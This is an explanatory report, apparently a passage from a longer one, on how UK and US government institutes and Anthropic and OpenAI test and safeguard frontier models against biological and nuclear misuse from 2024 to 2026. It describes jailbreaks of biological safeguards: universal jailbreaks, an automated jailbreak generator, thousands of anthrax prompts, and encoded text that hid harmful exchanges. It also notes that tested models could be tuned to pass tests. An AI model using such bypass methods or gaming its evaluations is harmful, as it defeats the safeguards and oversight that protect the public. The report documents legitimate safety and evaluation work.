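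None of the AI Security Institute's lists singles out biology. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 and covering two years of tests on more than 30 models, treats chemistry and biology together as one of three domains critical to security and innovation, alongside cyber and persuasion. Judging by their titles, at least eight of the institute's posts from January to October 2026 are mainly about cyberattacks or cyber defence, and two, both dated 26 October, are about biology. This public output suggests that cyber was the institute's main subject in 2026, but it exaggerates the difference in effort, because the institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks and can say more about hacking exercises than about pathogens.

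### How the institute tests a model for biological misuse

Testing begins when a developer lets the institute query the model, normally on the developer's own computers. This meant that employees who watched the tests could adjust a model to pass them. Under a compromise described by TIME, the companies keep no logs of the tests and don't require individual testers to identify themselves, and the testers enter no classified information. The testers ask about a harmless virus instead of a dangerous one. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, argues that a model able to give detailed advice on the harmless virus could do the same for the dangerous one.

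That is a reasonable inference about general laboratory skill, but it is less informative about safeguards, because a well-built classifier should let the harmless question through and block the dangerous one. Testing the safeguards therefore requires separate attacks using requests that the model is supposed to refuse.

The biological tests themselves come in several kinds:

- **Question sets.** Models answer open-ended questions on experimental design, laboratory technique and general biology. The institute's private biology set has more than 280 questions, and a chemistry set is about the same size. Biologists and chemists with doctorates or equivalent experience answer them too, as a baseline.
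- **Long tasks.** Models write a full protocol, the step-by-step instructions for a laboratory procedure. Other AI models grade it out of ten, and a score below five means that at least one essential component is missing. The institute had some of the protocols tried in a real laboratory to check that the grades meant something.
- **Agent tasks.** Models get tools such as web search and must carry out a piece of biological design on a computer.
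- **Studies with people.** Volunteers attempt a task with a model or with only the internet, either on paper or at a laboratory bench.
- **Attacks on safeguards.** Specialists pose as malicious users and try to get forbidden answers.

The institute repeats most of its automated tasks ten times for each model, for the same reason that Gryphon asked each question ten times in 2023.

The institute's access to new models has become less secure. In April 2026 UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Anthropic's Mythos model for testing. By September it was reporting that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Reports that month claimed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until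 after an American review. In October the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He acknowledged, however, that a country relying on someone else's technology must be realistic about how long any arrangement will last.

### What the biological tests have found

The institute's most complete public set of biological results covers models released up to October 2025. The institute reports most scores relative to experts' scores, so the absolute scores marked "about" below are calculated from those ratios.

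| Test | Expert score | Best model result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology questions | 38% | Up to 60% better than experts, or about 61% |
| Troubleshooting failed experiments | 44% | Almost 90% better than experts, or about 83% |
| Troubleshooting from photographs | 42%, 48% and 64% on three tasks | Overtook experts in mid-2025 |
| Writing a laboratory protocol | Takes an expert several hours | Feasible protocols since late 2024, in seconds |
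| Designing a plasmid, a small ring of DNA used in genetic engineering | No baseline given | Finds the component sequences but struggles to complete the design |

The troubleshooting scores may be the most worrying because they relate to tacit knowledge. A model first beat the experts on those questions in mid-2024, and by late 2025 every frontier model the institute tested could. Troubleshooting from photographs is closer to the help a beginner needs, since someone whose experiment has failed may not know how to describe what went wrong.

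An expert who scores 44% is answering hard questions in writing, without the sample in front of them, so a model can beat that score and still be a poor substitute for an experienced colleague. AI models also grade the answers, and the AI Security Institute is still working on ways to check how well they grade.

The studies with human participants come closer to measuring uplift. In one, people without relevant expertise wrote protocols for recovering a virus, some with a frontier model and others with the internet alone. The odds of writing a feasible protocol were 4.7 times as high in the group with a model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9, where 1 would mean no difference).

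The figure of 4.7 is a ratio of odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so it doesn't mean that the group with a model was 4.7 times as likely to succeed. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, their odds would have been 0.25. Multiplying that by 4.7 gives odds of 1.175, or a success rate of 54%. If half of the internet group had succeeded, the other group's rate would have been about 82%. The institute published the ratio without the two success rates, so readers can't tell whether the model helped people who would otherwise have had little chance of success or people who were already likely to succeed.

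This was also a writing task. For practical work, the institute reports only that, in its internal studies, novices given a model can succeed at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted the model more were more likely to succeed. It gives no numbers, and the correlation could easily mislead, because diligent people probably both ask more questions and do better work. This is much better evidence than an anecdote, but it is not yet a published measurement of how much a chatbot helps with laboratory work.

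### Attacks on safeguards, and what developers changed

Institute staff have found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of forbidden requests, in every system they have tested. The time this takes has varied enormously. They tried to extract answers to biological misuse requests from two leading models released six months apart. The first took an expert ten minutes using an attack that was already public, while the second required a new attack and more than seven hours, roughly forty times as long.

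The institute attributes the progress to extra layers of protection at several companies, including OpenAI's safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and to faster fixes for the vulnerabilities that testers find. When its attackers got past the safeguards, they received answers nearly as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards. The seven hours may also overstate the difficulty for a prepared group. In February 2026 the institute announced an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. When a New York Times reporter visited that spring, the staff were using an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts about anthrax until its safeguards failed.

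The testers send their findings to the company. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, says in a New York Times article republished by The Star that developers try to fix the problems and report back. Both Anthropic and OpenAI described such fixes in September 2025. Anthropic wrote that one universal jailbreak had hidden harmful exchanges in encoded text, which led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing only that vulnerability. OpenAI wrote that the institute had been attacking the biological safeguards of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 since May and had submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some of these led to engineering fixes and others to further training of OpenAI's classifiers.

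These are the companies' own accounts, and outsiders have little to check them against. Citing security and intellectual property, the institute often keeps private both its results and whether a company acted on them. Its public comparison of the ten-minute and seven-hour models names neither model. A developer can therefore cite the institute's testing as a credential without the public learning how its model performed. Irving told TIME that the science isn't strong enough to rule out every danger and that the institute does not certify models as safe.

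### What governments asked for at Seoul

The institute's tests were voluntary, but in 2024 developers promised to say what they would do with such results. At the Seoul summit on 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which carried no penalty for breaking them. Each company undertook to assess its models' risks before deployment, set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it would keep risks below those thresholds. If it could not keep them below the thresholds, it would not develop or deploy the model. The companies were to publish frameworks covering these commitments before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to explain how governments and other outsiders took part in their assessments.

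The Seoul commitments also let companies choose which dangers to address. The following day, ministers from 27 countries and the European Union were more specific. The severe risks they named included AI that helps non-state actors seeking chemical or biological weapons and AI that evades human oversight. By November 2024 the AI Security Institute was working with industry, academics and other governments on specific thresholds. A company writing its first framework that winter would have known that it was expected to cover biology. Three companies already had frameworks, and the Seoul summit could at most have reinforced their decision to include it.

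### MI5's ranking of the threat

Sir Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, said in his annual threat speech on 13 October 2026 that AI's potential to change the stakes on existing or new bioweapons was "the misuse case to which I'd attach greatest weight", as quoted in LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail*. He added that this potential was "not yet realised". CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons* (2026) reports the same warning.

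Answering questions afterwards, McCallum distinguished two dangers. The first is that unsophisticated terrorists, many of whom have wanted chemical or biological weapons for 25 years without getting them, might gain the knowledge if guardrails fail. The second is that AI might generate pathogens nobody has seen before. Chatbot safeguards mainly address the first danger.

He gave most weight to the misuse he had not yet seen because he ranked threats by severity rather than by observed cases. MI5 had already caught terrorists trying to use AI for reconnaissance and attack planning, and he described AI as "already supercharging" the contest between cyber attackers and defenders. Ranking threats by severity is defensible, and Anthropic reasons the same way. His speech a year earlier had made news for a different AI danger, reported in LBC's *MI5 looking at potential risk from out-of-control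 AI*.

McCallum's judgement may not be independent of the institute's. MI5's new AI Threat Assessment Centre will draw on expertise from UK AISI and other bodies, according to the Egyptian outlet El Balad's *الاستخبارات البريطانية ستؤدي دورًا رئيسيًا في مواجهة تهديدات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, which cites Politico. The wider government had its own reasons to take biology seriously. In a briefing for a research competition, the UK government (2026) called biosecurity risks collectively the most significant facing the country. The briefing also lists "mitigating risk of AI use to develop bioweapons" among the successes so far of the government's 2023 Biological Security Strategy. In October 2026 ministers also promised money for an AI Biosecurity Lab and a further £120 million for the institute, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

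### Whether the institute led or followed

It is hard to argue that the institute steered developers towards biology, because Anthropic and OpenAI had both tested for biological risk before it opened. The institute took up a category that developers were already using, and its chemical and biological work includes measuring models against the developers' own risk thresholds. It also grew closer to developers by hiring well-known researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which fits the shared-experts explanation at least as well as the government-demand one.

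The AI Security Institute has tested cyber abilities for as long as biological ones, yet in December 2025 it found that safeguards had progressed much less outside biological misuse. If official attention were enough, cyber safeguards should have improved at a similar rate. The institute's explanation is that a category with fewer innocent uses is easier to block without annoying legitimate customers. Programmers look for software vulnerabilities every day, while far fewer people have an ordinary reason to ask about the most dangerous pathogens. Biological safeguards may have advanced furthest partly because they lose developers the least business.

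The institute probably had more influence on how well the biological safeguards worked. It found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack (R² = 0.097, where 1 would be a perfect fit), and concluded that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on a company's effort and resources. The hours needed to jailbreak a model are therefore a rough, indirect measure of investment, which is useful because companies publish no budgets, and ministers can understand it. A company that had already decided to protect against biological misuse now had a government body testing whether the protection held, which gave it good reason to keep paying for repairs.

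The AI Security Institute has set more of its own agenda in its work on models that anyone can download, where users can switch a classifier off. With EleutherAI (a nonprofit research group) and the University of Oxford, it found that filtering a language model's training data could be more than ten times as effective against malicious retraining as defences added later. In October 2026 it tested filtering on open-weight protein models, which chatbot classifiers do not protect, and found it effective and selective, though not necessarily durable once someone retrains the model. If developers of protein models adopt filtering because of this research, that will be stronger evidence that the institute has influenced developers' priorities than anything in its record with OpenAI or Anthropic.

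## American government testing of AI models, from 2024 to 2026

After issuing Executive Order 14110, the Biden administration set up a testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, inside NIST. The institute couldn't require companies to submit models, and neither could its much better-funded British counterpart. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and told it to support American innovation. Officials also dropped several subjects from its stated work but kept biology.

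### The August 2024 agreements

On 29 August 2024 the institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company would give the institute access to major new models before and after their public release. They would also work together on ways to measure and reduce risks, and the institute planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the agreements were not legally binding.

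NIST's announcement refers to "a range of risk areas" without naming any, but biology may have been among them. Both companies had been testing for biological risk since 2023, and Biden's order had directed NIST to start work on biosecurity benchmarks.

The companies may have had another reason to sign. Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic sign deals with US govt for AI research and testing* (2024) reported that California legislators might vote that week on a bill to regulate AI broadly. A company that had just volunteered for federal testing could argue that it needed less state regulation, though the timing alone can't establish that this was the motive.

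### Who would test for what

*National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Biden, 2024) divided the testing among agencies on 24 October. The AI Safety Institute became the companies' main contact in government and took charge of voluntary, unclassified testing before release. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical weapons and what a model can do without human direction. Where appropriate, the institute would also test for harms such as discrimination and invasion of privacy.

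Biden excluded nuclear risk from the institute's work and assigned it to the Energy Department, mainly its National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The deadlines below are calculated from the memorandum's date.

| Risk | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | US AI Safety Institute | A roadmap by 22 May 2025 and an Energy Department pilot project by 21 July 2025 |
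| Nuclear and radiological | NNSA | NNSA, with a testing capability by 21 February 2025 |
| Cyber | US AI Safety Institute | National Security Agency, with a testing capability by 21 February 2025 |
| Autonomy | US AI Safety Institute | No agency named |

Biden also told the institute to test at least two frontier models by 22 April 2025, if companies cooperated, and to give developers guidance on measuring capabilities relevant to biological and chemical weapons. These deadlines all fell after he left office.

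The NNSA received the most detailed instructions. It had to build facilities where officials could test companies' models using secret nuclear information, and work out how to transfer the models there quickly and legally. It would test each model as supplied and, where appropriate, after further training that might make it more dangerous. It had to finish its initial evaluation within 30 days of receiving a model, and the Energy Department had to report to the president at least once a year on whether any model needed correcting.

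The memorandum gave biology a great deal of attention but no comparable facility. The agencies planning classified biological tests first had to consider how to keep other countries from mistaking the tests for weapons development. This is difficult for a government that has renounced biological weapons, because a simulated attack can look much like research for a real one. Responsibility was also spread across more agencies. The Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the institute were to write the roadmap together, in consultation with the Pentagon. The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE and NNSA Advance Historic Effort to Harness AI National Security Mission* described the department's role as leading nuclear and radiological testing and coordinating with others on chemical and biological threats.

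Officials recognised biological weapons as their responsibility, but they were better organised for classified testing of nuclear and cyber risks than of biological ones. This complicates the idea that governments favoured biology because they were already organised to deal with it.

The memorandum assigned its other biological tasks to agencies, as the executive order had, and did not require developers to add safeguards. The agencies had to support better synthesis screening and the development of medical countermeasures, and to convene researchers and scientific publishers to agree on voluntary standards for releasing biological models and data.

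### The TRAINS Taskforce

On 20 November 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the first members as the Defense Department, including the National Security Agency; the Energy Department and ten of its laboratories; the Department of Homeland Security; and the National Institutes of Health. The members were to write tests together and conduct joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises.

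The taskforce planned to cover all four kinds of CBRN risk, along with cyberattacks, threats to critical infrastructure and AI's uses in conventional warfare, and it left the list open for additions. The named subjects all concern security, whereas Biden's memorandum a month earlier included civil-rights harms.

TRAINS gave a small institute access to specialists it could not have hired. TRAINS also continued after the administration that created it left office. By May 2026, more than ten agencies were taking part, according to NIST.

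### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

On 3 June 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced that the U.S. AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. But he kept the voluntary agreements and the unclassified testing, and told CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

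His statement, as published by the U.S. Department of Commerce, does not mention autonomy, discrimination, privacy or nuclear weapons, though nuclear weapons had never been the institute's responsibility. The additions included comparing American models with those of adversaries and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems.

Lutnick did not explain what he meant by a "demonstrable" risk. If he meant that harm had already occurred, cyberattacks qualified much more easily than AI-assisted biological weapons. He may have meant that testers could measure the relevant ability, which they could do for biology with question sets and trials. Or he may have used the word only to distinguish dangers his administration took seriously from those it associated with its predecessor. Biological risks qualified under every reading except the first.

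In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie called the change a continuation of the core mission under a new name. That seems right for biological testing, since the House Science Committee (2026) still listed cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the risks CAISI works on in January 2026. Britain's institute had gone through much the same change a few months earlier. In both countries, the biological work survived because neither side in the political argument objected to it.

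The people who ran the government's tests may also have helped to keep biology among the risks tested. Steph Guerra, a biologist who moved into biosecurity after the COVID-19 pandemic began, worked at the White House science office and then at NIST. On a podcast from RAND (2026), where she now works, she said that at NIST she had "built out the federal government's capacity to evaluate AI models for national security vulnerabilities". She divides the biological danger into helping people who seek a weapon, helping them evade controls on materials, and designing agents that don't exist in nature. Her career links the White House, the testing institute and RAND, which had helped with Biden's order. The shared-experts explanation predicts connections like this, but this one doesn't show that she gave biology more weight than the evidence justified.

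### Biosecurity in the AI Action Plan

Biosecurity groups were lobbying the new administration before Lutnick's announcement. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025) submitted recommendations in March under the heading "Biosecurity is a Good Investment for National Security and the Market". NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wanted the White House to raise the AI Safety Institute's standing so that the institute could evaluate biological and other risks. Both groups presented biosecurity as a way to protect America's lead in AI, an argument that suited the new administration better than an appeal for caution.

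The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025, is mostly about building AI faster. It describes AI as "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, AGORA database of AI policy documents, 2025). It also tells NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guidance on managing AI risk. But it has sections on investing in biosecurity and on testing frontier models for national-security risks. Bullock (2025) singled out the testing section for praise in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

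Melissa Hopkins, who works at the Johns Hopkins centre, went through the biological provisions one by one. According to Hopkins, in *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan*, they included:

- **Synthesis screening.** Every institution with federal research funding would have to use suppliers that screen orders and verify customers. The White House wanted enforcement instead of relying on suppliers' or buyers' promises.
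- **Data sharing.** The White House science office would bring government and industry together so that suppliers could warn one another about possibly malicious customers.
- **Evaluations.** CAISI would work with national-security agencies and researchers to build tests and keep them up to date, and would test frontier systems in partnership with their developers.
- **Recruitment.** Agencies including CAISI and the Energy Department would give priority to hiring leading AI researchers.

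Hopkins noted that several of these matched her centre's main recommendations. The match shows that the specialists and the White House agreed, but not whether either persuaded the other. The screening requirement renewed a policy from Biden's revoked order. President Trump had already restored that policy in his own order before the plan appeared. Officials had until 1 August 2025 to revise the screening framework, and the White House issued its policy on certified suppliers 15 months after that deadline.

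Hopkins also worried that CAISI would test too much. She wanted it to start with outcomes on the scale of a pandemic and work back to the abilities that could cause them. Running dozens of tests for every kind of biological harm would be expensive and might direct attention to smaller dangers. She observed that frontier companies were already largely taking that approach. If so, developers were doing more biological testing than even a specialist who favoured government evaluation thought the government should do. That would be hard to explain if companies did only what officials asked.

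Hopkins was more concerned about models trained on biological data. The largest she knew of, Evo 2, had used 2.25×10²⁴ operations in training, more than 20 times the biological reporting threshold in Biden's order and about 2% of the general one. The thresholds no longer applied by then, and she recommended that CAISI approach the developers of the few most capable biological models and offer to test their models.

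### The 2026 agreements

On 5 May 2026, NIST announced in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined the programme. CAISI had renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to fit the new administration's priorities. NIST again announced testing for national-security risks without specifying which ones.

Press coverage focused on hacking. The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* connected the agreements with models' growing ability to find and exploit security flaws, and MeriTalk mentioned Anthropic's discussions with officials about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills. Neither article mentioned biological weapons.

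| Announcement or policy | Risks it names | Notable omissions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic agreements, August 2024 | "A range of risk areas" | Every specific risk |
| National Security Memorandum, October 2024 | Biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological, cyber, autonomy, civil rights | No major weapons category |
| TRAINS Taskforce, November 2024 | Biological, chemical, nuclear, radiological, cyber, critical infrastructure, conventional military | Autonomy, civil rights |
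| CAISI statement, June 2025 | Cyber, biological, chemical, foreign influence through AI | Nuclear, autonomy, civil rights |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Biological and cyber, among others | Misinformation, which NIST had to delete from its guidance |
| Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreements, May 2026 | "National security-related capabilities and risks" | Every specific risk |

All four of the documents that list specific risks include both biology and cyber. On this evidence, American officials treated biology as one of two leading concerns rather than as the top one.

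### How a test works

A test starts when a developer gives CAISI access to a model, often one it has not yet released. NIST reports that developers frequently reduce or remove the model's safeguards first. This is sensible, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have helped. But officials learn little about the version the public will use by testing an unprotected model, so they have to test the finished safeguards separately, as UK AISI does.

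Government evaluators then question the model and set it tasks. CAISI leads the unclassified work, and specialists from other agencies can join through TRAINS. The agreements also support tests in classified settings. Outside consultants can tell a company whether an answer about virology is correct, but they may not know whether it reveals classified information.

CAISI reports its findings to the developer. Biden's memorandum required the institute to also share its results and any suggested fixes with the president's national security adviser before the model's release. NIST now describes the aim as "driving voluntary product improvements", so the developer decides what to change.

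Testing gives officials an early look at new models, and NIST lists a better understanding of international competition among the benefits. Developers get free expertise, some of it unavailable anywhere else, and can tell customers and legislators that the government tested their models. They can say this whatever the results, as they can with UK AISI's tests.

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations. NIST's announcement did not include the models' names, the results or the number of evaluations that concerned biology. Submitting a model costs a developer much less than running a classifier on every conversation. The agreements are therefore good evidence that companies wanted a working relationship with the government, but they do little to show how much those companies spent on biological safeguards.

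### The nuclear classifier

In 2025 the NNSA went further and helped Anthropic build a safeguard, though it concerned nuclear weapons. The two had begun working together in April 2024, six months before Biden's memorandum. The executive order had already told the Energy Department to plan tools for evaluating nuclear and other threats, so there was some official demand before the collaboration began.

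Anthropic needed the agency's knowledge because much of the information about nuclear weapons is secret. Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about weapon design can be classified from the moment someone produces it, even if they used only public sources. Princeton CITP's *AI "Born Secret"?* describes the case of John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate who designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information in 1976. The government classified his work and made it illegal to distribute. A company that hired physicists to write a thorough nuclear test could face the same problem. For biology, by contrast, Anthropic had been able to hire Gryphon Scientific and start asking questions.

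NNSA staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment. They then gave Anthropic a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. According to Anthropic, the agency wrote the list at a classification level that allowed the company to receive it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations in real time.

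The NNSA could not share secret examples to test the classifier, and Anthropic didn't want to give a government agency its users' conversations. Instead, Anthropic used sample prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones, some harmful and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier, the NNSA checked the resulting labels, and the two repeated the process to improve the classifier's precision.

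The classifier labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly. It caught 94.8% of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025) first described the other 5.2% as harmless conversations that the classifier had mislabelled, then corrected this to harmful conversations that it had missed.

If every error was a missed harmful prompt, then the misses were 3.8% of all prompts and 5.2% of the harmful ones, so about 73% of the test prompts were harmful (3.8 / 5.2 = 0.73). In a set of 300, that would be about 219 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11, and only 81 harmless ones.

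Real conversations are different, because almost everyone who asks Claude about nuclear physics has an innocent reason. Suppose that one in every 1,000 nuclear conversations is harmful and that the classifier wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. A classifier with that error rate would have about a 45% chance of a perfect score on 80 harmless prompts. Out of 100,000 real conversations, it would catch about 95 of the 100 harmful ones but also flag 999 harmless ones, so more than nine in ten of its warnings would be false. The one-in-1,000 figure is only an illustration, and the proportion of false warnings would be higher if harmful conversations were rarer.

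Something like this happened when Anthropic tried the classifier on real traffic. During a period of news about the Middle East, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. Anthropic corrected these mistakes with another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together to give more context. Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught deliberately worrying prompts entered by the company's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running. That is a fair test, but Anthropic gave no example of the classifier catching a real attempt to get help with a weapon.

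The classifier was still experimental when Anthropic announced it in August 2025, and it monitored part of Claude's traffic. Anthropic planned to share the method through the Frontier Model Forum and presented the partnership as a blueprint for any developer willing to work with the NNSA.

### How much nuclear risk a chatbot adds

One can reasonably doubt that the classifier prevents much, since chatbots can't supply fissile material. Phillips's paper design from half a century ago suggests that basic information was not the main obstacle even then.

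Bajema and Zarka's *Revolution or Evolution?* (2025) supports this doubt more systematically. In a year-long study funded by the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, they surveyed specialists on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and held a workshop with people from government, universities and industry. They looked five to ten years ahead and summarised the nuclear results as "Efficiency, Not Accessibility", meaning that AI might make a weapons programme work better without enabling more people to have one.

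Bajema and Zarka argue that warnings about AI often don't address why someone seeking a weapon would use AI at all. They add that greater ability doesn't create the intention to use it, and that a group that obtained dangerous materials would still have technical difficulty delivering a weapon and keeping control of it. AI models also need large amounts of relevant training data, which is hard to get for a subject that governments have kept secret for 80 years. Bajema and Zarka acknowledge that their study depends on expert judgement because there are few historical cases to learn from.

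Anthropic answers that nuclear conversations are "rare but high-stakes". A small reduction in the chance of a nuclear attack could be worth a lot, and monitoring a small number of conversations shouldn't cost much. Making a weapons programme more efficient can also be dangerous. A government that already has fissile material doesn't need a chatbot to make a weapon possible, but it might benefit from one that saves time. Inspectors have often relied on the size and visibility of nuclear facilities, and a programme that made fewer mistakes might leave less for them to find.

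This reply works better for nuclear testing than for the classifier. A state weapons programme would be unwise to enter its problems on an American company's website, and it could download an open-weight model that has no classifier. The classifier is more relevant to amateurs, who are the least able to get nuclear material. The NNSA's findings from its year of questioning Claude would be the best evidence on either side, but Anthropic's account includes the classifier's scores and not those findings.

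The case for putting biology first has to rest on the easier access to materials and the ability of a disease to spread. Scepticism about nuclear risk isn't enough by itself, because the same study summarises its biological results as "New Efficiencies, Old Hurdles", which is hardly more alarming.

### What a ready partner can explain

The NNSA was exceptionally well prepared to work with a developer because it had the relevant classified knowledge, a clear responsibility for nuclear weapons and a secure place to test Claude. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to work with it. Axios describes the partnership as an effort to find ways to deploy Claude safely in top-secret environments, at a time when AI companies were selling their models to the government at deep discounts.

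Anthropic would probably not have built this classifier without the agency, at least not in this form. The classifier therefore supports the government-demand explanation, because Anthropic built it in a domain where officials were willing and able to help, even though there was little evidence that chatbots add much danger there.

Three months before announcing an experimental nuclear monitor on part of its traffic, Anthropic had activated much more demanding protections for Claude Opus 4, with biology as a major early focus. Yet the NNSA had a far clearer mandate for classified nuclear testing than any agency had for biological testing. If developers invested according to how ready a government partner was, nuclear safeguards should have been the stronger ones. Anthropic could proceed on biology without waiting for an agency because private specialists and published science gave it enough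 to work with. It also judged the biological danger to be greater.

Government help of this kind is uneven across types of harm. Anthropic suggested that other "national security domains" could copy the partnership, but a developer worried about discrimination or harm to an individual user has no equivalent of the NNSA to supply a list of warning signs. Biden's memorandum asked for tests of such harms only "as appropriate", and seven months later Lutnick left them out.

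## The biological safeguards that Anthropic and OpenAI switched on in 2025

Anthropic first activated its strictest biological safeguards in May 2025 and OpenAI did so in July, while the White House was losing most of its biosecurity staff. If developers built these safeguards mainly because officials wanted them, the work should have slowed that year, but it sped up. The year is therefore a useful test of the government-demand explanation, though an imperfect one because some federal demand remained and more was coming from the European Union and California.

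### Fewer biosecurity officials in Washington

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Former officials told The Washington Post that the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security at the end of Biden's term (The Philadelphia Inquirer ran the article as *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*). The team shrank quickly after Trump returned, and at times nobody in the White House worked solely on biosecurity. Those who filled in included a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from RAND and an Air Force doctor.

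The administration also removed everyone from the White House pandemic office and closed the health-security unit of the National Security Council. It broke up parts of the Department of Homeland Security and the intelligence director's office that dealt with biological threats. Funding fell much less than staffing. The Council on Strategic Risks, a security think tank, found that biosecurity spending across several departments peaked in 2024 and declined only slightly in Trump's first year.

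The former officials spoke anonymously and some may have had grievances, but the White House didn't dispute their account of the staffing when The Philadelphia Inquirer asked about it. A spokesperson replied that Biden's larger team had still produced an inadequate screening policy. The loss of staff left fewer people to ask developers for test results, understand them and follow up.

On 5 May 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. According to NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, the order would strengthen synthesis screening and oversight of research that could cause a pandemic. It also paused gain-of-function research, a loosely defined category that includes experiments making a pathogen spread more easily. NTI welcomed the screening but feared that the pause could halt large areas of life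 science. The order shows that the president took biological risk seriously, but the measures NTI describes concern laboratories, their funders and DNA suppliers, and none calls for safeguards from AI developers.

CAISI also kept biosecurity as one of its subjects in June 2025. The AI Action Plan gave biosecurity further support, but it came out on 23 July, after both companies had switched on their safeguards.

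### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

Anthropic's safety framework sorts protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Until May 2025, every Claude model ran under ASL-2, which included training to refuse dangerous weapons questions. ASL-3 requires much stronger defences against misuse and theft. A model needs them if it can "significantly assist" people with basic technical backgrounds in obtaining, producing or deploying CBRN weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). The company measures that assistance against the tools available in 2023.

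Anthropic applies the stronger protections whenever it can't show that a model is safely below the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May, it said in *Activating ASL3 protections* that it had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them and might remove them if further tests showed that it didn't.

Anthropic had made its choice before it had those test results. After releasing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, it decided to give its next most advanced model the extra protections even if nobody had shown they were needed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had improved somewhat on tasks related to biological weapons, and Anthropic expected later models to come near the threshold. It wanted to have the protections ready in time and to practice running them. It could still have reversed the decision based on the Opus 4 tests.

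The results were mixed, as the system card that Anthropic published with the Claude 4 models shows:

| Test | Anthropic's line | Claude Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plan-writing trial | Up to 2.8 times the internet group's score is acceptable; 5 times or more adds significant risk | 2.53 times |
| Two long virology tasks | Below 50% rules the danger out; above 80% rules it in | 83% and 72%, with five attempts |
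| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above it |
| Weapons-knowledge questions | Matches or beats experts on 27 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| General laboratory biology | Human level on all four sets of questions | Three of four |

Only one of the virology tasks produced a score above a threshold Anthropic had set for concluding that the danger was present. The image-based questions from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test couldn't distinguish Opus 4 from its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the earlier model had already beaten the experts and Anthropic had released it under ASL-2. Opus 4 scored one question lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on weapons knowledge, though Anthropic considers that test unreliable because people grade the answers by hand.

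In the plan-writing trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards off. Specialists at Deloitte, which had bought Gryphon Scientific's business in 2024, graded the plans. The internet group averaged 25% (± 13), the Claude Sonnet 4 group 42% (± 11), and the Opus 4 group 63% (± 13). Every participant made at least one mistake serious enough to count as a critical failure.

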